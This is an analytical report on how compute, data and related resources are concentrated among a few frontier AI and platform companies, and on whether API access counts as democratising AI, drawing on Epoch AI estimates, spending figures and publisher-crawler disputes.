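# Concentration of computing power, data and talent in frontier AI, and why API access is not democratisation

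## What "democratising AI" can mean

Technology companies, researchers and governments use "democratising AI" to mean spreading artificial intelligence beyond the few organisations able to build it, but they disagree about what should spread. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have mostly meant access, with more people and businesses using AI, usually by paying for a service that the company runs. Critics answer that paying users get a model's output but no control over the model, so power stays with those who already had it.

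Both camps say they fear concentration. Karen Kornbluh, who formerly ran the US government's National AI Office, writes in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that a handful of companies now control the chips, the cloud, the models and the apps. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcaster in August 2026 that he worried a few companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…* (2026). The camps disagree about the remedy, particularly about whether selling access to a model spreads power over AI or only spreads its use.

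### Models, access and the layers of supply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it using software that passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use computing capacity, or compute, and a frontier model needs far more of it than an ordinary office owns.

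Whoever holds a model's weights can run and modify the model. A developer that wants to keep the weights to itself can sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends requests over the internet to a model running on machines the provider controls and receives answers, but the customer never has the model. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. OpenAI does both. Its most powerful models stay closed, Wheatley notes, though in 2025 the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

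Delivering AI to a user takes more than a model. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the supply chain into five layers: hardware (chiefly chips), cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products are built) and applications. A tenant who uses an app to draft a letter to their landlord sees only the application. The small firm that sells the app may rent its model from a developer by API, the developer may rent servers from a cloud company, and the cloud company has bought chips from a chipmaker.

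According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, these markets are shaped by high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects, all of which tend to favour firms that are already large. Many of those firms are platform companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple, which run large search, social media, cloud, mobile or shopping services that other businesses depend on. World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire*, an article on the same research, places the big technology companies in all five layers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominating cloud computing worldwide. When one company operates in several layers (vertical integration), a newcomer to one layer may have to buy inputs from a company it competes with.

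### How the slogan arose

A reporter for eWeek (2017) credited Salesforce, a business-software company, with coining "democratizing AI". Microsoft took up the phrase in 2016, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a company conference that Microsoft had set itself the goal of democratising AI (transcript, *Satya Nadella*, 2016). On a companion page, *Democratizing AI*, Microsoft promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible for all". It planned to build AI into digital assistants, put it in every application, offer the same capabilities to outside developers as APIs, and let anyone use its AI supercomputer through the cloud. The page opened with a comparison to the printing press, which is slightly awkward because a printer could own a press, while Microsoft was offering the use of a computer that it owned.

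Google's version was similar. In March 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then the new chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, said that the next step for AI "must be democratization", by which she meant lowering the barriers to entry for developers, users and enterprises. In January 2018, Google's *Cloud AutoML* observed that only a handful of businesses had the talent and budgets to make full use of machine learning, and introduced a drag-and-drop service that let a company upload its own images, train a custom recognition model and run it on Google Cloud. Customers with little expertise could now make their own model instead of only using a ready-made tool, but they still relied on Google's machines and methods. This was consistent with Google's definition of democratization, which did not promise anyone a say in decisions.

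OpenAI made a larger promise when it launched as a non-profit in December 2015. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The announcement now on OpenAI's website says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement has "as is possible safely". Safety was a condition of the promise from the start, and it later became one of the company's reasons for keeping its models closed.

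Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (November 2016) described democratising AI as an ambition Microsoft shared with OpenAI, and announced that OpenAI had chosen Microsoft's Azure as its primary cloud service. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for cloud compute, supercomputers and staff, and it set up a "capped-profit" company that could take outside investment and pay investors a limited return.

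OpenAI launched its first commercial product in June 2020, an API to models of the GPT-3 family. Developers could send in text and get text back, for almost any task in English. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling an API instead of releasing the models openly. First, the revenue would pay for research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used the weights, whereas an API might make the models accessible to small ones. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse by restricting or ending access to the API, which it could not do once people had downloaded the weights. Developers had to pass a review before their applications went live, and OpenAI said it would terminate access for uses such as harassment and spam.

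That short list already contains most of the later argument. The second reason is a good case for seeing API access as democratisation. The third is that the provider can adjust or withdraw what it has sold. The provider presents this as an advantage, while critics use it to argue that API access is not democratisation.

In September 2020, Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" and described this as an opportunity to expand its AI platform "in a way that democratizes AI technology" (Microsoft, 2020). OpenAI's notice the same day left out the word "exclusive" and assured API customers that nothing would change for them (OpenAI, 2020). A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the exclusivity gave the company unique access to the code behind the model, so that it could build GPT-3 into its own products. Everyone else, from researchers to hobbyists, could still send requests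 to an API that ran on Microsoft's cloud. Whether that counts as democratisation depends on how one defines the word.

### Four meanings

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted the ways in which AI companies use the term and found four.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces and help with adoption. Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application is an example. Democratising development means enabling more people to help design and build AI. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government paid for it. Sharing a model can help democratise development, but models can be shared to different degrees. Seger and colleagues list gated access, API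 access and downloads with some components held back as options between a secret model and a fully public one.

Democratising profits means sharing more widely the money that AI earns for the organisations that build and control it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the US West Coast. One proposed mechanism is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company binds itself in advance to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world economic output. That is currently more than a trillion dollars, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profits were higher than any company's in history.

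The fourth meaning, democratising governance, concerns decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, built and shared, and who makes those decisions. Seger and colleagues cite Meta, which has put some difficult policy questions to representative deliberations. In these, people selected at random to mirror a population hear from experts and then make recommendations.

Democratising the use, development or profits of AI means widening access to something, while democratising its governance means making decisions through a fair procedure. These goals can conflict, because a fair procedure may well result in less access, as it does with prescription medicines. The clearest case is Stability AI, which released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download and modify. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said that the company trusted the community more than "a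 centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?* points out the irony that a single unelected company had decided by itself that everyone should have a dual-use system, good for making art and also for making fake and damaging images of real people. The release widened use and development but did nothing to democratise governance.

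The same objection applies to keeping a model closed. OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-3 behind an API and license it to one partner was as unilateral as Stability AI's decision to give its model away. Seger and colleagues object to the lack of a democratic procedure in both cases. They conclude that governance should come first, since the other three kinds of democratisation are worth having only if the people affected want them. A speaker who means "available to everyone" should say something like "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

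That is sensible advice about wording, but it is harder to act on because the procedures for making decisions democratically are weak or missing. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that legislatures stall and have no authority beyond their borders, and that participants in public consultations are usually self-selected. If nobody has built a legitimate way to decide, wider access may be the only kind of democratisation available for now, and a provider can fairly say that it is better than none.

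Others have also distinguished access from decision-making. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) reserves the word "democracy" for collective decisions in which participants have some kind of equality at an essential stage. Researchers often use the term as loosely as companies do, according to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), which attributes the confusion to a lack of engagement with theories of democracy. OpenAI now accepts the distinction, at least in its published principles. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) lists "democratization" first and says it requires both access for everyone and that key decisions about AI be made "via democratic processes", not only by AI labs, but it names no such process. The post also says that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for safety. It promises to tell people when the principles change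 but does not promise to consult them.

### Leased access and its defence

The providers' best argument is that hardly anyone can afford to build a frontier model or run one privately, so for almost every customer the alternative to renting is going without. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where what people did with the current mattered most in the end. A household could run a water pump without owning a share in the power station. OpenAI likewise wants to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an artificial general intelligence of their own to use as they choose.

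Using AI can also shift power, which critics sometimes overlook. Seger and colleagues mention people who cannot easily reach a doctor, and people with little schooling who can now write a formal complaint that an official will read. A cheap chatbot changes their standing with institutions that used to ignore them, even if they have no influence over the company that runs it.

Rehak (2025) writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that "access is then leased to users, but the control remains with the owner." Rehak considers the talk of democratisation an economic agenda, because it offers businesses broad usage but gives communities no part in design or control. Giving communities a part would be difficult, because a large language model requires global data collection, quality checks, training, and correction by human workers, many of them in the Global South, and the developer has to keep repeating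 this work as data and systems age. Only organisations with a great deal of capital can keep that up. Rehak calls such AI the nuclear power of the digital world, a centralised technology that only powerful entities can run.

Providers also set the terms of API access. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes outside developers building critical parts of their work on interfaces they do not maintain, so that a retired model or a new usage policy can disrupt a business or a research project. Providers can also cut a customer off altogether, and some have. On this view, it makes little difference that the service is cheap. The Decoder similarly argued that Altman's principles emphasise access and do not present competition among providers as the alternative to concentrated power, which allows OpenAI to remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation.

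Critics disagree about whether open-source AI would decentralise power. A 2024 essay published by the think tank Chatham House argued that it would, and cited BLOOM and Stable Diffusion as proof that this is possible. Rehak doubts it, since a downloaded model does not come with the means to make the next one. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a forum for people who run open models themselves, accepts the argument of Widder and colleagues that even the most open models remain out of reach without data-centre-scale compute. But it found that users still valued keeping their data on their own machines and being safe from silent updates.

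The providers' socket analogy and the critics' reactor analogy do not contradict each other, because they address different things. The providers' case is mainly about the use of AI, while the critics' case is about its development and governance and, to a slightly lesser extent, its profits. Rehak's argument is also partly a factual claim about cost and scarcity, and it would weaken if many organisations could build competitive models or if customers could easily change provider.

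The rest of this report therefore assesses each resource and each form of access against all four meanings: who can use AI as a result, who can build it, who keeps the money and who makes decisions about it.

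## Computing power: who owns it and who uses it

Rehak's comparison of AI with nuclear power depends on the fact that a frontier developer needs an enormous amount of compute, which few companies can supply.

Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments come first because nobody knows in advance which model design, data mix or training method will work best. Researchers train many smaller models to find out, and they also run existing models to generate artificial training data. Once they have made these choices, they carry out the final run, which produces the model the company releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. It put OpenAI's projected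 research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion.

The quoted cost of training a frontier model usually covers only the final run. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which redraws figures from Epoch AI's database, the most expensive run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The estimate includes the cost of each run's energy and of the share of the chips' working life it used. In an earlier analysis that also counted research staff, Epoch AI found that staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and energy only 2–6%. It expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

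If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer from the leader can build something similar for a fraction of the price. This weakens the argument that the cost of compute keeps newcomers out, but the rival still has to wait for someone else to do the expensive research.

Every request to a model uses compute, so the cost of inference grows with the number of customers. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and inference used about half of its compute in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

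### Where supply is narrow

Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC also manufactures chips for most of Nvidia's competitors, so a buyer who switches to another designer's chip often still has to wait for capacity at the same factories.

The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that give it fast access to the model's weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes, so even a model from 2020 needs at least five of them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) lists them with Nvidia, TSMC and Broadcom (which helps Google produce its own chips) as the handful of companies that capture much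 of the value in data-centre equipment. Memory limits how much inference the world can run. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million AI agents working at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

The chips then have to go into a building with cooling and a very large supply of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Energy is a small part of the total cost, so the difficulty is mostly getting enough power to the site on time. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that do little except rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave ended 2025 with about 79,000 chips it had bought but could not yet run, because the power for them was not due until early 2026. At $30,000 or more each,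 that is over $2 billion of idle equipment. Klein notes that Anthropic has told investors it has made arrangements involving dedicated power generation.

Even the largest buyers cannot get enough computing power. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

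### Advance orders and in-house chips

When chips are scarce, it helps to order early and in bulk. In January 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of server racks with Nvidia's then-new Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI, large buyers also get a discount of about 5–10% on Nvidia servers compared with neoclouds. If these buyers make up half the market, each dollar they spend buys only 3–6% more chips than it would at the average price, so the discount is a modest advantage. Some neoclouds also get early access to new chips, but they cannot easily match the size of the large buyers' orders.

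Those orders now extend years into the future. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy servers, power or buildings later, and it stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). By the end of September, its purchase commitments alone had reached $924 billion, and leases that had not yet started and other obligations brought the total to $1.08 trillion, some of it due after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

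Meta's AI spending commitments exceed $800 billion, and those of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together exceed $3 trillion, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). These totals are rough because the companies count commitments differently. They also cover very long periods. Slightly less than half of Meta's total is data-centre rent, to be paid over up to 30 years. Still, a start-up with no revenue could not sign contracts like these, and suppliers plan their factories around the companies that can sign them.

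The other way to get chips ahead of other buyers is to design them. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, and Microsoft has the second-generation Maia 200, which it has promoted as cost-efficient. S&P Global (2026) describes the Maia 200 as part of a wider move by the cloud companies towards vertical integration. Designing a chip pays off only for a company that will use it in huge numbers and already has data centres to put it in. Google spent roughly $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's prices but still faces the shortage of manufacturing capacity and memory. One industry analyst has said that a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities anyway.

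### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that own data centres on the largest scale, held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The five are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. All except Oracle, a database and business-software company, were already among the dominant platform companies before the AI boom. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

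Google owned the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to them. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and CoreWeave about 850,000.

Nobody keeps a public register of who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI infers ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. To split that half, Epoch AI uses estimates by outside analysts. Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI then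 checks the result against each company's capital spending and runs simulations to allow for uncertainty. Google's and Amazon's own chips are simpler to allocate because Epoch AI assigns all of them to the company that designed them.

The method counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It leaves out the relatively few chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It also compares chips by peak speed, which ignores memory, and memory matters a great deal for inference. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, so the later shares are partly extrapolated. The finding that five companies own most of the world's AI compute would still hold if the errors were fairly large, but the eight-point rise is less certain.

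The trend may be slowing. For most of 2025, the large cloud companies, excluding Meta, accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the five hyperscalers, including Meta, accounted for slightly over half, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth.

### Who uses them

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, whether or not they owned the chips. SpaceXAI in the table is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX.

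| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own data centres |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's own data centres |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

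OpenAI and Anthropic rank first and third here but hardly appear among the owners, because they rent nearly everything from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Both have competed at the frontier while owning almost no chips, and one of them probably used more compute than Google's own AI laboratory. This suggests that a company can build frontier models without owning data centres. Renting does less to spread profits or decision-making, since the owners collect rent whichever lab succeeds and choose who gets capacity when it is scarce.

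Epoch AI's evidence is better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for three years running, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications to convert those figures into numbers of chips. Part of the evidence for Anthropic is an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier divisions of their parent companies, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent's compute they get. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute.

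The figures also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI suggested that including them would add about a quarter to each lab's total.

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used around 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share was about half. Epoch AI itself concludes that the five probably used less than half.

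The rest has many other uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use its Gemini models. Meta needs many chips for the recommender systems that choose the posts and advertisements in an Instagram feed. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use compute too.

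That remainder could shrink quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and continue to quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this naïve, and it assumes that two years of growth will continue for another five. But the hourly rental price of AI chips, which small developers also have to pay, already rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause.

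The distinction between owners and renters is also becoming less clear. Anthropic has told investors that it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure, partly to depend less on cloud companies. Klein expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become large direct buyers of equipment. SpaceX now rents out some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### What the owners spend

How long the labs can grow at this speed depends on how fast the owners build. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion on buildings, servers and other long-lived equipment in 2025, up from $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

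| Company | 2025 spending ($ billion) | 2026 plans, as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 |
| Google | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Total | 416 | 720–740 |

Other published totals differ, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts 2025 spending at nearly half a trillion dollars. That total includes Oracle, which spent about $35 billion, and the remaining gap probably comes from how leases are treated. Epoch AI extended the trend to project $770 billion for the five companies in 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the same $416 billion for 2025 but $777 billion for 2026, apparently because it uses analysts' expectations, while Fitzgerald uses the companies' own.

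Klein's figure of $1 trillion is an annual rate based on the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it also covers Oracle and SpaceX. Plans from early in the year, such as the $660–690 billion for five companies in Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026), are out of date.

All of these totals include some spending on things other than AI. Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery trucks, which accounted for most of the $38 billion it spent outside its cloud business in 2025. The research firm Dell'Oro, which counts only data centres, puts that year's spending by the four largest American cloud providers at just over $340 billion, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. On any of these counts, one of these companies still spends hundreds of times more in a year than a single final training run costs.

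Even the platform companies can no longer pay for all this computing power out of current income. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

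These companies therefore stand apart partly because of their ability to borrow, which depends on profitable older businesses and on investors' patience. That patience has limits, and Chittum notes that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after those results, wiping out $500 billion of market value. If investors refused to pay for further growth, construction would slow, but the companies would keep the chips and buildings they already had.

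### Distribution between countries

American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI together own nearly 80%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American hyperscalers, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. Including them would raise China's share to between about 6% and 13%.

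A country can host a large data centre and still have little say over who uses it. The United States hosts 55% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity, up from 52% three years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in CIO Dive. These figures cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 58% of the world total, more than the United States hosts, so at least some of their capacity must be abroad.

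Some governments are trying to change this by backing computing projects at home, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". Such projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. The company says demand comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, all of which are rich countries. Private companies generally own the machines, even where a government has backed the project.

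Epoch AI sorts chips by owner, not location, so its estimates don't show which countries have no AI data centres. Developers in those countries have to rent compute from abroad, so they are subject to the laws of both the country where the chips are located and the country that controls the chips' export. Some Chinese companies rent leading American chips in foreign data centres, a practice that US export rules still allowed in early 2026.

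## Data: what the platform companies hold and what others can buy

A developer that has rented enough chips still needs data. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text in a vast and fairly indiscriminate collection. The model then learns to do useful work through fine-tuning, which uses smaller sets of examples, corrections and practice tasks.

The short paper *Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures* observes that newcomers can scrape the web or download Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but that this data is mostly useful for pretraining. Fine-tuning depends more on records of what people want and prefer, which the largest platform companies hold in great numbers: Google from search, Meta from social media and Amazon from shopping.

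| Kind of data | Examples | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Articles, forum threads, published code | Anyone with a crawler, unless the site blocks it |
| Purchased or licensed works | Books, news archives | Anyone who can pay |
| Private platform data | Search logs, viewing histories | The platform and anyone it chooses to supply |
| Records of AI use | Requests, corrections, accepted edits | Mainly the company that runs the product |
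| Specially made data | Expert answers, practice tasks, synthetic text | Anyone with enough money and compute |

### How the open web narrowed

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Publishers long tolerated search crawlers because search engines sent them readers. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, said that Google once made about two crawls for each visitor it sent and now makes 13 to 16. Radsch put Anthropic's figure as high as 73,000 crawls per visitor.

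A site can use a public file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, can block crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains. By September 2026, 17% of the sites it serves refused AI training and under 1% refused search, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. Most sites therefore remain open, but counting sites may understate how much useful data crawlers have lost. Radsch cites research by the Data Provenance Initiative that found a growing share of the most important sources for AI training is off-limits to crawlers.

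Lawsuits have also put a price on some data. In July 2026 a US court gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, for using pirated books to train Claude, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). An earlier ruling in the case held that AI companies may train on legally bought books but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are still suing, Outlook Business reported.

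The $3,000 is the price of settling a piracy claim, so it is a poor guide to what a book is worth as training data. If other courts accept the ruling on purchased books, a developer could buy half a million books at $20 each for $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. The settlement equals only about two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure, but it would have bankrupted a start-up with a few million dollars.

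Licences avoid that risk. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The report credits Cloudflare's blocking with giving publishers the leverage to negotiate, but the count starts two years before Cloudflare changed its default, so it can't show how many deals the blocking produced. Weiss and colleagues also concede that most licences are bespoke and unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost.

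Individually negotiated deals suit large companies on both sides. A local newspaper has little chance of negotiating with every AI developer, and a small developer has no team to approach thousands of newspapers. Start-ups such as TollBit and ProRata have set up marketplaces to connect publishers with developers. According to Radsch, TollBit charges publishers nothing, ProRata takes 50%, and Microsoft, itself a large buyer of content, now runs a marketplace too. Radsch also says that Microsoft and Google can promise to cover their customers' copyright liability, which smaller firms cannot afford to do.

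### The crawler publishers cannot afford to block

Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, both to build its search index and to gather material for AI. A publisher that blocks Googlebot disappears from a search engine that supplies about 88% of referral traffic, according to Weiss and colleagues' figures. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate crawlers for training, which publishers can block without losing search traffic.

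According to Cloudflare data in Palmieri and Hufnagel's *Google's AI advantage*, Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many different pages over two months as Anthropic's crawler, 1.8 times as many as OpenAI's and three times as many as Meta's. It reached more than 700 times as many as the crawler for Common Crawl's free archive. Cloudflare's customers blocked other popular AI crawlers nearly seven times as often as they blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

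These figures deserve some caution because Cloudflare sells blocking tools and runs a content marketplace. Its estimates also vary, and The Decoder reported earlier figures of 3.2 times for OpenAI and 4.8 times for Anthropic. Blocking can't explain the whole gap, since few sites block Bingbot, yet it reached fewer pages than either OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawler. The gap also depends heavily on how many pages a company has its crawler fetch, and a search company has reasons to fetch pages that it would never use for training.

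Publishers have some control over how Google uses their pages. A robots.txt setting called Google-Extended lets a site refuse to have its pages used to train Gemini models without leaving search. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was therefore too sweeping when he said, according to The Decoder, that sites could not refuse AI training without vanishing from search. Google-Extended also covers grounding (looking up pages to support an answer) in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service. Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026) explains that the setting does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search. Publishers have a stronger complaint about these answers, which can replace a visit to their sites.

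Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted on that complaint in June 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their search content from training, fine-tuning and grounding, inside and outside search, and forbids it from demoting publishers in ordinary search results for doing so. The rule applies to what UK users see. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to provide controls for individual pages, according to a CMA summary (2026).

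Palmieri and Hufnagel wanted the CMA to make Google split its crawler in two, so that publishers could block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA decided that a second crawler covering the whole web would cost much more than better controls, partly because small costs to each publisher add up across many sites.

Cloudflare reached a similar compromise. It had planned to block Googlebot on sites that refused AI training, but in September 2026 it introduced a setting that keeps such sites in search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. As Rijo describes the setting, Cloudflare blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The search companies' crawlers still collect the page, along with a request not to train on it. Microsoft plans to honour that request only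 from early 2027. A site can also block all of these crawlers, but it then loses its search traffic.

### Private records and the feedback loop

Scrapers can copy much of what people publish on a platform, such as posts, videos and code, but not the platform's records of what people searched for, clicked on or stopped watching. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that dominant companies gain their advantage from combining layers of such data across several markets, so a regulator who looks at one product at a time will miss it.

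The usual worry is that this advantage reinforces itself. Users' clicks, complaints and corrections show which results worked. The company uses those reactions as training signals to improve the product, which attracts more users, who produce more data. An IMF (2025) magazine article treats this loop as an established fact and adds that the largest companies can buy whatever data they lack.

*Is Data Really A Barrier to Entry?* (2026) disputes the theory, held by the US Federal Trade Commission among others, that a few firms with large stores of user data could gain an unassailable lead in generative AI. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) says there is little empirical evidence for such effects. The loop would also fail if extra data added little to quality or if users didn't notice the improvement.

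### How much extra data improves search

Search engines have the longest record of this kind of learning. In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, Liu, McAfee and colleagues (2017) followed new queries on two large search engines and found that results improved as clicks accumulated. They also noted that learning slows with each additional data point, so any serious newcomer might be able to get the most valuable part of the data.

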